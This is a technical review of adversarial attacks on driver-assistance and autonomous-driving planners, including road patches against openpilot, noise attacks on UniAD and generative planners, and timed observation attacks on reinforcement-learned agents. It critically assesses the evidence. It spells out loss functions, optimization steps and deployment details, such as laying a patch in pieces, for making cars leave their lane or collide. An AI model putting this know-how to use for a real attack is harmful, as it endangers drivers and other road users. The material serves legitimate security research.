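### The Dirty Road patch

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020; published at USENIX Security 2021) presents a patch that keeps working as the car drifts. The patch looks like the adhesive sheets that road crews use to cover cracks, with a pattern of white dirt on it. The attacker needs full knowledge of the target software, which openpilot's public code provides, and a recording of one ordinary drive along the target road.

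Sato and colleagues accounted for the car's drift with less computation than DeepManeuver, which later ran a simulator inside the optimization. Their program warps each recorded frame into a bird's-eye view, pastes in the patch, warps the image back and feeds it to openpilot. The kinematic bicycle model then computes where the resulting steering angle would take the car. The program shifts and rotates the next bird's-eye image to match the car's new position and heading, and repeats the process for every frame of the drive.

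The obvious objective would be the steering angle, but openpilot's controller isn't differentiable. Sato and colleagues instead bend the path that the controller tries to follow:

$$f=\sum_{t}\Big(\sum_{d\in D_t}\nabla\rho_t(d)+\lambda\lVert\Omega_t\rVert_p\Big)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the desired path at frame $t$, $\nabla\rho_t(d)$ is its slope at point $d$, and $D_t$ is the set of points along it. The sign of the first term depends on which way the attacker wants to push the car. The second term penalizes visible dirt, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. At each step, the program averages the gradients from all frames on the bird's-eye view of the patch, giving more weight to frames in which the patch fills more pixels. It then updates the pattern and simulates the drive again.

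Several rules keep the patch inconspicuous. The dirt is gray or white, covers at most half of the pixels by default, and must stay darker than the lane lines. If the patch covers a real lane line, the program redraws the line on top. The attack would be easier without this rule, but a driver or road crew would be more likely to notice the patch.

An attack succeeds if the car leaves its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of a driver's reaction time. To leave its lane, the car must move 0.735 m sideways on a highway and 0.285 m on a narrower local road.

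### What was real in each Dirty Road test

Sato and colleagues ran four kinds of test. None combined a full-size patch on a road with a moving car.

| Test | Patch | Car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 scenarios from recorded California drives | Digital, in recorded frames | Motion model | Left the lane in 97.5 to 100% of scenarios, after about 0.9 s on average |
| Miniature road, scale 1:12 | Printed on paper | None; a real openpilot camera on a tripod | Steering output 24.5° left, against 0.9° right without the patch |
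| LGSVL driving simulator | Virtual, 70 m long | Simulated | Hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run |
| Toyota Camry at 28 mph | None; the team injected the attack's effect into the software | Real | Hit cardboard boxes in 10 of 10 runs, and in 0 of 10 without the attack |

The tests on recorded drives provide the broadest evidence and show that the synthesized drift matters. With a patch area 36 m long, the full method succeeded in every scenario, while a patch optimized with expectation over transformations from single frames succeeded in 50%. With 12 m, the rates were 66% and 0%. Solid white lines in the same 12 m area succeeded in only 2.5% of scenarios, even after the program had tried every placement. Simple lines therefore had little effect on openpilot unless they were very long, although they were enough to disrupt an imitation-learned network in CARLA.

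Sato and colleagues used the same motion model to generate the patches and to evaluate them, which is a weakness. To compensate, they added random position errors, and the success rate was still 95% when the car was on average 1 m from where the optimization had assumed. Patches made for one of three openpilot versions (0.5.9, 0.6.6 and 0.7.0) also worked on another in 63% of cases on average.

On the miniature road, the same printed patch kept the steering output between 20 and 24.5 degrees to the left under twelve lighting conditions. The brightest was 1,210 lux, about as bright as an overcast midday, while bright sunlight is around 111,000 lux. DeepBillboard's posters lost much of their effect outdoors, so it would be useful to test a road patch in direct sunlight.

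The Camry test instead examined whether the car's other safety features would prevent a crash. The lane departure warning didn't sound because it used the same corrupted lane detection. The forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated. The test is good evidence that a wrong lane output can cause a crash in a real car, but it doesn't show that a patch on a real road would produce that output.

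Attackers could lay a large patch on a busy road in pieces. The team estimated that two people could place a 1.8 by 7.2 m piece in 5 to 10 seconds, and an attack with eight such pieces still succeeded in 93.8% of the recorded scenarios. In an online survey of 100 people shown images from the driver's seat, fewer than 25% said they would have taken control one second before the car left its lane, even with the most visible version of the dirt.

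Liang and colleagues repeated the attack in LGSVL and examined the data passed between openpilot's stages. The confidence scores for both lane lines fell sharply before the car reached the patch. The planner therefore relied more on the network's suggested path, but the patch had bent that path too. The hand-written planner offered little protection because both of its inputs came from the same network. The car drifted more than 1 m, into the opposite lane, and returned after passing the patch. When the dirt covered only 10% of the patch, the car wobbled but stayed in its lane.

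### Later versions of openpilot

Tests on later versions of openpilot have covered less. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) used version 0.8.9 in a real 2020 Lexus NX, but the attack targeted the estimated distance to the car ahead, which the system uses to control speed. In one test, the onboard computer ran a second copy of the network on live camera images with a digitally added patch. The distance estimate was off by 16.2 m on average.

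Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested version 0.9.7 in the MetaDrive simulator. They describe this version as end-to-end, with a network that plans the car's trajectory directly from camera images. They changed the network's output, including the curvature that the car should follow, by amounts reported in earlier attack studies, rather than optimizing a patch for this version. They then measured how well emergency braking, warnings and drivers coped with the wrong output. Sideways errors were hard to correct, though very alert drivers did much better. The experiment doesn't show whether a dirty patch can still cause such errors in the newer network.

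### Patterns that walk with the car

A pattern on the road disappears from view once the car has passed it, but pedestrians can keep pace with a slow car. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) put an adversarial pattern on pedestrians' shirts in CARLA to make the car stop for a stop sign that wasn't there. The pattern was a red camellia, altered so that YOLOv5, a common object detector, would classify it as a stop sign.

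Of the 27 driving agents from a CARLA competition considered as targets, only SimLingo, a vision-language driving model, reliably stopped at stop signs. The results therefore apply to one policy, and only in simulation.

The whole pattern on one pedestrian's shirt was too small and never stopped the car, whether the pedestrian was standing or walking. The group then split the pattern between two pedestrians, one slightly behind the other, so that the halves lined up in the camera image. The table shows how many of ten runs ended in a full stop that the model attributed to a stop sign.

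| Shirts of the two pedestrians | Standing | Walking with the car |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial flower | 0 | 5 |
| Ordinary flower | 0 | 3 |
| Plain | 0 | 1 |

Movement seems to matter, because by Fisher's exact test a difference of 5 against 0 in ten runs each would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The evidence that the adversarial pattern matters is much weaker. A difference of 5 against 3 would arise by chance about 65% of the time, and the model reported more stop signs per detected pedestrian with the ordinary flower than with the altered one. The group had also removed a stop sign that normally stands at the simulated junction, and SimLingo sometimes reported one there even when the pavement was empty.

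## Altered camera images against multi-task and generative planners

Much of the evidence on newer planners comes from digital attacks, which alter the recorded camera images, usually by amounts too small for a person to notice. Billboards, road patches and printed shirts instead change the scene in front of the car.

A steering network has one output for an attacker to change. Besides planning a path, a multi-task planner such as UniAD tracks road users, maps the road, predicts how others will move and estimates which areas they will occupy. Each of these tasks has its own training loss, which an attacker can try to raise. But a perception error doesn't necessarily produce a bad path, since the planning module also receives map features and the car's intended motion.

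### Noise between the modules

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, added noise to UniAD's camera images and to four of its internal signals: the features of tracked road users, the map features, the predicted motion of other road users and the intended motion of the ego vehicle. They left out the occupancy forecast because UniAD uses it only in a final collision-avoidance step, which has no usable gradient.

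The attack maximizes the sum of the five task losses, minus a penalty on the size of each noise $N_i$ with weight $\sigma_i$:

$$L_{track}+L_{map}+L_{motion}+L_{occ}+L_{plan}-\sum_i \sigma_i\lVert N_i\rVert_2$$

In each of ten rounds, the attack runs the whole network with the noise in place and then updates all five noises together, much as PGD does. On recorded nuScenes drives, the group compared it with two attacks that change only the images. Planning error is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, averaged over the next three seconds.

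| Attack on UniAD | Tracking recall | Planning error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.449 | 1.09 m | 0.32% |
| One noise pattern for all images | 0.095 | 1.31 m | 0.45% |
| Separate noise for each image | 0.051 | 2.90 m | 2.27% |
| Module-wise noise | 0.051 | 5.37 m | 4.33% |

Module-wise noise did the most damage, but it was applied in four more places than the image attacks were. An attacker who can edit signals inside the running network could replace the planned path directly, so the experiment is more useful as a test of how errors build up from module to module than as a realistic attack. A defense called module-wise adversarial training uses this kind of noise during training.

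In *RobustE2E*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the attack on UniAD and on ST-P3, a simpler planner with one task each for perception, prediction and planning. They also tested five image-only attacks and 17 kinds of ordinary corruption, such as fog, blur and sensor noise. Module-wise noise raised UniAD's planning error from 1.08 to 2.68 m and ST-P3's from 1.58 to 5.46 m. The UniAD figure is half what Wang and colleagues found, but the two studies used different noise limits and numbers of rounds, so the figures aren't comparable.

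Averaged over all attacks and corruptions, the planning error grew by about 58% for UniAD and 82% for ST-P3. Jiang and colleagues conclude that integrating many tasks makes a planner more robust, because the tasks can correct one another. That may be right, but the two networks differ in much more than their number of tasks, so this comparison can't settle it. Random noise alone raised ST-P3's error to 4.07 m, more than any of the image-only attacks did, while UniAD's error stayed between 1.27 and 1.32 m under all four categories of ordinary corruption.

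The group then added noise at one place in UniAD at a time, aiming it at either the nearest task or planning. Noise aimed at the nearest task increased the motion prediction error by 2.32 m on average, compared with 0.19 m for noise aimed at planning, but noise aimed at planning did more harm to the planned path. An attack can therefore badly degrade an intermediate task without doing much to the path, and the reverse is also possible. This is a reason to distrust studies that attack a planner's object detection and infer that the car would crash.

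Only ST-P3 went through a closed-loop test in simulation. Jiang and colleagues computed one noise pattern per camera on nuScenes images and added it to the simulated cameras in CARLA, on two routes in three kinds of weather. Route completion fell from 100% to 65%, and CARLA's overall driving score from 88.2 to 29.5, so noise computed on real photographs also worked on simulated images. The group also made a small robot car swerve on a 6 m² test track, but that car ran a simple network that outputs target coordinates, and they reported no success rates.

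### Planning scores that barely depend on the cameras

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the single noise pattern cut UniAD's tracking recall by almost four fifths but raised planning error by only 0.22 m. This small increase may not indicate robustness, because it has another possible explanation that applies to open-loop tests in general.

Many planners receive the car's own speed and heading along with the images. Most recorded driving is straight and steady, so speed and heading alone are enough to predict the next few seconds well. If a planner without cameras assumed constant speed and direction while the human driver braked gently, at 0.5 m/s², its prediction would be off by 0.25 m after one second, 1 m after two and 2.25 m after three. The average error would be 1.17 m, close to UniAD's 1.09 m with all its cameras working. On steadier stretches, the error would be smaller.

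Some planners have learned to rely on the car's speed and heading, and their open-loop scores barely change when their camera images are removed. An image attack on such a planner looks weak because it changes an input the planner hardly uses. The same planner could fail in traffic, where speed and heading don't reveal a stopped car ahead. An open-loop test hides this failure because the recorded car brakes at the right moment and the planner then receives the lower speed as input.

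Running each planner once with blank images would take little compute and would show how much of its score depends on the cameras. An attack that harms planning at least as much as blank images do has removed most of what the cameras contributed. Neither Wang's nor Jiang's comparison includes such a run, so their small planning errors are hard to interpret. The large ones are easier to interpret, since a planner that ignored its images could not have gone from 1.09 to 2.90 m under image noise.

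### One pattern for steering and speed

Attacks on steering networks mostly leave the speed alone. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, a method that appeared in a journal in 2024, look for one faint pattern that disturbs steering and acceleration together in every frame of a video clip. For control $i$ and frame $x$, the loss is

$$L_i=\frac1\beta\exp\Big\{-\frac1\beta\big(m_i(x+\tau)-m_i(x)\big)\,d_i\Big\}$$

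where $m_i$ is the network's output for that control, $\tau$ the pattern, $d_i=\pm1$ the direction in which the attacker wants to push and $\beta$ a constant. The loss shrinks as the output moves the way the attacker wants. Its gradient shrinks too, so when the program adds up the losses over all frames, the frames that have moved least have the most influence on the next update.

The attack can still end up changing mostly one control. If steering is easy to disturb, for example, its loss falls quickly while acceleration hardly changes. At every step, the program therefore compares how fast the two losses are falling and gives more weight to the slower one. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version with equal weights, which did worse in most cases.

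The tests used 14 clips of 15 to 66 frames, half simulated and half real. None of the three target networks is a multi-task planner. CILR and CILRS learned by conditional imitation, and MotionTransformer also receives optical flow, a map of how each pixel moves between frames. The pattern changed the steering by an average of 29.2 degrees on CILRS and 25.6 on CILR, but only 3.54 on MotionTransformer. These changes were 6.6, 8.6 and 2.93 degrees larger than DeepManeuver's. Speed deviations averaged 11 to 22 km/h.

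The comparison puts DeepManeuver at a disadvantage, because it was built to alter one billboard while a simulator moves the car. Zhang and colleagues let it alter the whole image and tested it on a recorded clip, where the car never leaves its path. Their own pattern is universal only in the sense that it has to work on all the frames of one clip, and a new street needs a new pattern.

### An altered image from a generative model

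Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, don't add noise to the pixels. They use a flow-matching model, an image generator that learns a velocity field along which random noise turns into a picture. The program first compresses the camera image into a smaller code and runs the flow backward to find the noise $z$ from which the generator would produce that image. It then changes both the noise and the velocity $u$ and generates a new code in a single step:

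$$z_{adv}=z+\delta_z-(t_{start}-t_{end})\,(u+\delta_u)$$

Decoding $z_{adv}$ gives an image that looks almost the same as the original. The attack adjusts $\delta_z$ and $\delta_u$, both within fixed limits, to push the features of the target's Transformer backbone away from their normal values. The objective gives extra weight to the road and to the regions the backbone attends to most, and it does not include the planned path.

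The attack takes gradients through the target's own backbone, although according to the abstract the attacker only needs to know that the target contains a Transformer. Only transfer to planners whose backbones the attacker can't access would support that claim. Zeng and colleagues do report strong transfer, and they also report that both VLA models and modular planners drove much worse in CARLA. "One-step" refers to generating an image, but the attack repeats that step, with a pass through the backbone each time, until the changes are strong enough.

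### How generative planners choose a path

If half the drivers in the training data pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that outputs a single path may learn the average, which goes straight into the obstacle. Generative planners avoid this by considering many candidate paths. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) presents DERAIL, an attack that targets how these planners choose between candidates.

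The four planners attacked on NAVSIM all score candidate trajectories using camera features and follow the one with the highest score. None separately checks that the chosen path is free of obstacles. DiffusionDrive produces its candidates by refining 20 typical trajectories in two steps of a diffusion model (a generator that works by removing noise). The other three, from the GTRS family, choose from a large fixed list. GTRS-DP has 4,096 trajectories and a single score learned from human driving. GTRS-Aug has 8,192 and GTRS-Dense has 16,384, and both add learned predictions of collisions, road departure, time to collision and progress.

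A planner that chooses between scored paths can be fragile because a small change in the scores can change its choice. Suppose the car is approaching a slower vehicle and the planner has two candidates. Slowing down takes the car 20 m forward in four seconds and scores 2.0. Keeping speed takes it 40 m forward, into the other vehicle, and scores 1.8. If noise in the image lowers the safe score by 0.12 and raises the dangerous one by 0.12, the scores become 1.88 and 1.92, and the planner chooses the path that leads to the crash. Each score changed by less than 7%, but the end of the chosen path moved by 20 m.

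More generally, let $\Delta Z$ be the change in the camera features, and suppose no score can change by more than $L\lVert\Delta Z\rVert$. A candidate that trails by a margin $m$ can then win only if

$$2L\lVert\Delta Z\rVert>m$$

Bouzidi and colleagues state this as a sufficient condition, meaning that any feature change above the threshold flips the choice. Their derivation supports only the claim that a change below the threshold can't flip it. The formula is therefore closer to a safety guarantee for planners with large margins than to a proof that the four planners are vulnerable, so the evidence for vulnerability has to come from the experiments.

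### DERAIL's relaxation and loss terms

Picking the highest score gives the attacker no gradient. Until the choice flips, a small change in the image leaves the path exactly as it was. DERAIL therefore replaces the chosen path, during the attack only, with a weighted average of all candidates $\tau^{(v)}$ with scores $\ell_v$:

$$\hat\tau_\beta=\sum_v \mathrm{softmax}(\beta\,\ell_v)\,\tau^{(v)}$$

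In the example with $\beta=1$, the safe path has a weight of 0.55 and the dangerous one 0.45, so the averaged path ends 29.0 m ahead before the noise and 30.2 m ahead after it. This distance changes smoothly with the scores, so the attacker can follow its gradient. With $\beta=10$, the averaged path ends 22.4 m ahead before the noise, closer to the planner's real choice of 20 m. The test uses the planner's normal selection.

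The attacker then pushes the averaged path in three directions. Let $x_t$ be the forward and $y_t$ the sideways position at time $t$ of $T$, and $\Delta_t$ the distance between neighboring waypoints. The forward aggression term rewards distance covered and penalizes swerving:

$$\mathcal L_{aggr}=\frac1T\sum_t x_t-\gamma\sum_t|y_t|$$

The boundary term rewards drifting sideways, both on average and at the peak:

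$$\mathcal L_{bound}=\frac1T\sum_t|y_t|+\mu\max_t|y_t|$$

The braking term rewards short distances between waypoints and abrupt changes of speed:

$$\mathcal L_{brake}=-\frac1{T-1}\sum_t\Delta_t+\lambda\sum_t(\Delta_t-\Delta_{t-1})^2$$

DERAIL maximizes a weighted sum of the three. None of them involves other vehicles, so the attacker doesn't need to know where those vehicles are. Even so, a path that goes too far forward in traffic tends to cause a collision.

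The terms partly work against each other, since one rewards distance and another rewards stopping. Bouzidi and colleagues removed them one at a time, apparently on 79 scenes, judging by the percentages. Without the forward-aggression term, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 63.3 to 40.5%. Without the boundary term, the share of its paths that left the road fell from 40.5 to 3.8%. Removing the braking term raised the collision rate for three of the four planners, most clearly for GTRS-Dense (from 48.7 to 57.0%), so an attacker who only wants crashes would leave it out.

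### What DERAIL did to the four planners

For the digital attack, the group altered only the front camera's image, by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, with 20 steps of PGD for each frame. They also pasted a patch over the nearest vehicle, half as tall and half as wide as the vehicle appears in the image. The table gives the fall in NAVSIM's planning score relative to the clean score, and the share of scenes in which the planned path causes a collision. A path that hits something or leaves the road scores zero.

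| Planner | Score drop, digital | Collisions, clean → digital | Score drop, patch | Collisions, clean → patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 60.0% | 1.0 → 38.4% | 13.4% | 1.3 → 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 80.1% | 11.3 → 50.7% | 2.9% | 9.3 → 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 72.9% | 9.5 → 45.0% | 7.4% | 2.6 → 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 39.8% | 7.9 → 25.8% | 3.3% | 0.7 → 2.9% |

The paper's conclusion gives digital collision rates of 25.8 to 60.4%, but 60.4% is the rate at which GTRS-DP left the road.

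The choice of objective mattered more than the amount of noise. With the same limit on image changes, an attack that only pushed image features away from their normal values left DiffusionDrive's collision rate at 1.0%, while DP-Attacker, an earlier method for robot arms that increases a diffusion model's denoising error, reached 21.0%. The first result is a reason for some caution about the flow-matching attack, which also works on features, although its weighting toward the road may help. To see why the attacks differed, Bouzidi and colleagues compared each attack's gradient with the direction in which an image would have to change to cause a collision. On two drives, the average cosine similarity was 0.35 and 0.50 for DERAIL and close to zero for DP-Attacker.

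Computing noise for one frame takes one to two seconds on the group's graphics card, which is too slow for a car that replans several times per second. The group therefore also computed one noise pattern in advance and applied it to every frame. On a subset of the drives, collision rates with this fixed pattern were still 34.7% for DiffusionDrive and 44.7% for GTRS-DP, but only 15.2% for GTRS-Dense, compared with 11.1% without an attack. These collisions all occurred in NAVSIM, which simulates a single four-second plan. A car in traffic would replan from new images before the four seconds were over, and the experiment doesn't test whether it would recover.

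The patch was much weaker, and even these results probably overstate its effect. The group calls the patch universal, but according to the appendix, they trained a separate patch for each driving log (one continuous recording) and tested it on scenes from the same log. They also pasted the patch into the images digitally and didn't print one to see how much of its effect would remain on a real car.

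### Why a 100% success rate means little

DERAIL's digital attack has a 100% success rate on all four planners. This isn't directly comparable to a collision rate of 25.8%, because Bouzidi and colleagues count an attack as successful if the planning score falls at all. The reported rates are multiples of 1/70 or 1/67, so they apparently count whole driving logs, each with many scenes. If so, 100% means that the average score fell at least slightly on every log.

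Harmless changes also score well on this measure. A patch of random colors counted as successful on 42 to 55% of the logs, close to chance, while collision rates barely changed. On GTRS-DP, the optimized patch reached 61% and the random one 55%. In a separate test on a single log, the random patch had a 100% success rate against GTRS-Aug, but the collision rate did not change.

The success rate is an equally poor indicator of whether a defense helps. Smoothing the images before they reached DiffusionDrive cut its collision rate under attack from 44.3% to 27.2%, but the success rate stayed at 100%. Smoothing, random noise and color changes did not help the three GTRS planners.

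Success rate also overstates transfer between planners. Noise computed on GTRS-DP and applied to GTRS-Aug had a listed success rate of 100%, but it lowered the planning score only from 0.84 to 0.80. Transfer to GTRS-Dense was somewhat stronger, lowering the score from 0.86 to 0.78, and transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS family was close to zero. The GTRS planners share an image backbone and process images at the same resolution, while DiffusionDrive uses a different backbone and a quarter of the pixels. An attacker without the weights of a company's planner would face at least as large a gap.

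## Attacks on policies trained by reinforcement learning

The planners attacked on NAVSIM each made a single plan, whereas reinforcement-learned agents choose a new action at every step to maximize total reward over a whole drive. An attacker can also plan over the whole drive and wait for a moment when a small error would cause a crash.

### Why a large error can be harmless

Many attacks on these agents are greedy. At every step, the attacker looks for the input change that pushes the current action farthest from what the agent would otherwise have done. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls such attacks myopic. Braking hard on an empty road is a large error but only loses time, while a slight acceleration some way before an intersection can bring the car there at the same time as a truck.

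An attacker could instead minimize the agent's total reward. This accounts for future steps, but driving agents are also rewarded for speed. In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) trained agents whose reward at each of up to 30 steps is their speed divided by 15 m/s. A collision subtracts 1 point and ends the drive. A car that stands still for all 30 steps earns 0, while one that drives at full speed and crashes in step 15 earns about 14, so an attacker who minimizes this reward would rather stop the car than crash it.

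Reward was a poor measure of danger in the group's results. One attack made an agent crash in 79% of drives and left it with an average reward of 19.8. A random attack made the same agent crash in 47% of drives but left it with a lower average reward of 17.2, partly because it slowed the car down. In both papers, the adversary therefore earns reward only for collisions.

### False observations of an unchanged world

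*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes attacks on an agent's input as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states $s$, actions $a$, a reward $R$, the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count less. The adversarial version adds a set $B(s)$ of false observations that the adversary may show the agent when the true state is $s$.

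The agent chooses its action from the false observation $\hat s$, but the world moves on from the true state. For example, a car with a slightly wrong GPS position may plan a route that would be safe from that position and hit a wall because it is actually somewhere else. For a fixed policy $\pi$, let $\tilde V(s)$ be the expected discounted reward from state $s$ under the strongest possible adversary. It satisfies

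$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big]$$

The policy $\pi$ depends on $\hat s$, while $p$ and $R$ depend on $s$. The minimum covers both immediate and later rewards, so the adversary will do less damage now if that leads to more damage overall. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for $\tilde V$ converges to the true value, so the worst case for any fixed policy can in principle be computed.

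Finding a good policy for this setting is harder than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where some deterministic policy is always optimal. Zhang and colleagues gave a three-state example in which the policy that would be optimal without an adversary gets no reward, because the adversary always shows it a state that calls for the wrong action. A policy that acts at random still gets some reward because it ignores its observations. Zhang and colleagues also proved that sometimes no single policy is best in every state.

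Another of their theorems limits the damage. The loss in value is at most $\alpha$ times the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities for the true and the false observation. This distance runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap, and

$$\alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times the largest reward. Two values can differ by at most 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only if the distance is below about 1%. It is more useful as a motivation for robust reinforcement learning, which trains policies to act similarly on similar observations, than as a guarantee for a finished driving agent.

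### Training the adversary

An adversary can treat a fixed agent as part of the environment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* to turn the search for the best attack into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's action is the false observation, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward.

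In practice, the adversary is a neural network that takes the true state $s$ and outputs a change $\Delta$. The program clips $s+\Delta$ to the allowed set, runs the agent on the result and uses the outcome to update the adversary. The attacker doesn't need the agent's gradients, but has to run the agent many times.

In one of the group's examples, the agent moves on a small grid with a target and several traps, choosing its moves from an exact table rather than a neural network. The adversary may report a neighboring cell instead of the agent's real one, which is enough to send the agent into a trap repeatedly. A flawless perception network would not fix this, because the agent's route is only good if the reported position is exact.

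The group then compared attacks on simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, every attack could change each observed value by at most 0.15. The agent's average reward was 7,117 without an attack and 5,486 with random noise. A greedy attack that maximizes the change in the action at each step cut it to 1,836, and the learned adversary cut it to −660 by making the robot run backward. The gap is large, although the learned attack had some advantage because the group reported its best result from several settings. None of the four test environments involved driving.

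### Attacks at a few critical moments

Fan, Lei and colleagues applied a learned adversary to driving in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The agent drives a car that has to turn left across traffic at an intersection without signals. It receives 26 numbers, which give its own speed and heading and the distance, direction, speed and heading of each of the six nearest vehicles within 200 m, and it receives no image. It controls only acceleration and braking.

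Their argument is that a crash is possible only during the few seconds in which the car crosses the intersection, so changing every observation is wasteful and easier to detect. The adversary may attack at most $\Gamma$ times per drive:

$$\max_{x,\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\sum_t\gamma^t\bar r_t\quad\text{with}\quad \hat s_t=s_t+x_t\delta_t,\quad |\delta_t|\le\epsilon,\quad \sum_t x_t\le\Gamma$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if the adversary attacks at step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\bar r_t$ is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. One step of the attack runs as follows:

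1. The adversary receives the agent's observation, the action that the agent intends to take and the number of attacks left.
2. It outputs a switch action between −1 and 1, which triggers an attack if it is zero or higher, and a lure action, which is the acceleration that it wants from the agent.
3. If the switch is on, a gradient method computes a small change to the observation that moves the agent's output toward the lure action. The group used PGD and FGSM, which takes a single gradient step.
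4. The agent acts on the changed observation.

During training, a drive ends as soon as the adversary has used up its attacks, because the training data would otherwise contain many steps in which the adversary can no longer attack.

The table shows collision rates over 100 test drives with FGSM, with the average number of attacks per drive in brackets. The random attack picks a lure action at random at every step. PPO, SAC and TD3 are general reinforcement learning algorithms, and FNI-RL is a method for safer driving.

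| Agent | No attack | Random, every step | Learned, every step | Learned, critical moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 46% (25.8) | 98% (17.4) | 96% (2.5) |
| SAC | 0% | 47% (24.6) | 94% (20.1) | 88% (2.7) |
| TD3 | 20% | 76% (22.2) | 100% (17.4) | 94% (2.0) |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 49% (23.9) | 100% (16.7) | 94% (2.8) |

Two or three well-timed attacks were almost as effective as attacking at every step. The adversary used about three attacks whether the limit $\Gamma$ was 5 or 10. When the adversary could set the car's acceleration directly, collision rates were 94 to 100%, only slightly higher than when it made small changes to the observations.

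The abstract's claim of more than 90% collisions within three attacks "in most cases" is too strong. The collision rate reached 90% in 12 of the 24 combinations of four agents, three traffic densities and two gradient methods, and only 8 of those 12 averaged three attacks or fewer. In light traffic, the rate ranged from 64 to 84%. The claimed gain of at least 130% in "attack efficiency" comes from a formula that multiplies the collision rate by $e^{-0.05n}$ for $n$ attacks, so the size of the gain depends on the group's choice of 0.05.

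The agents were also weak drivers. Each trained for only 12,000 steps, or 400 full-length drives, and TD3 crashed in a fifth of its drives even when not attacked. A better-trained agent might leave larger gaps to other cars and give the adversary fewer opportunities.

The size of the changes also matters, but the paper gives no value for the limit $\epsilon$. If the program scales distances so that 200 m equals 1, a limit of 0.05 would let the attacker move a car by 10 m in the agent's input. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), which tests a defense, PPO and FNI-RL agents succeeded in every drive without an attack. At $\epsilon=0.07$, the best existing method succeeded in 38.7% of drives, and ordinary reinforcement-learned agents did little better than chance.

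Limiting the number of attacks makes the adversary harder to train, because it rarely causes a crash by trial and error and so rarely receives a reward. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, train a network to imitate recorded successful attacks by earlier adversaries. They then penalize a new adversary for deviating from this network, reducing the penalty as the new adversary's own attacks improve. They report higher collision rates and more stable training than with earlier attacks.

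### A pattern that leads the car to a chosen place

Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, attacked an image-based driving agent by changing the scene instead of the agent's input. They used CarRacing-v0, a simple game in which a car drives alone around a track. The agent receives the last four grayscale frames, viewed from above, and controls steering, acceleration and braking.

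The attacker places a rectangle of 25 by 30 pixels on the ground beside the track and chooses a target image that shows where the car should end up. In the hijacking attack by Boloor and colleagues, the painted lines had to reproduce a recorded sequence of steering angles. Here the attacker specifies only the destination, and the optimization finds the actions that lead there:

$$\min_{\|\Delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\|o_t-o_{target}\|_2^2$$

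To use gradients, the attacker has to know how a change in the pattern $\Delta$ affects the view $o_t$ at each later step $t$, and the game doesn't provide this. The attack therefore uses a trained model of the game's dynamics. The training data came from drives with random noise added to the agent's actions, so that it would include a car leaving the track. One network compresses each view into a short code, and a recurrent network predicts the next code from the current one and the action.

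The attack runs for 1,000 rounds of 25 steps each. At each step, the program draws the pattern into the view as it would appear from the car's current position, runs the agent and predicts the next view. At the end of the round, it adds up the differences from the target image and traces the gradient back through the predictions and the agent to the pattern.

The pattern was limited to $\epsilon=0.9$, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Because the pattern replaces the ground instead of being added to it, $\epsilon$ caps its brightness, and a cap of 0.9 allows almost any picture. With a cap of 0.1, the optimized pattern changed the agent's actions no more than a random one did.

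The group tested one straight section, one left turn and one right turn. The optimized patterns reduced the agent's reward over the 25 steps by 18%, 32% and 32%, respectively, while random patterns reduced it by 0%, 0% and 11%. The car reached the target position in all three cases but not the target orientation. On the straight, it ended up partly off the road, although the target image showed it completely off. The paper reports no success rate over repeated trials, so the results don't show how reliably the attack works. The attack weakened when the object was partly out of view, either because the group placed it farther from the track or because the attack lasted long enough for the car to drive past it.

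### What an attacker would need

The agents in *Less is More* receive a list of vehicle positions and speeds, which in a real car would come from a perception system. An attacker needs access to the car's software to change those numbers directly. Without that access, the attacker would have to make the perception system misjudge particular cars by particular amounts at the right moment, and the experiments don't test whether this is possible. *Less is More* also describes its attack as black-box, but FGSM and PGD need the policy's gradients and the paper mentions no substitute network, so in practice the attacker also needs the policy's weights.

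An agent that sees images is more exposed to outsiders, since anyone can put an object beside a road. But Buddareddygari and colleagues also assume full access to the policy and a car with similar dynamics for collecting data. Their agent sees the track from above, a view they compare to a simplified lidar image. A camera behind the windshield would see the same pattern much smaller and at a steep angle.

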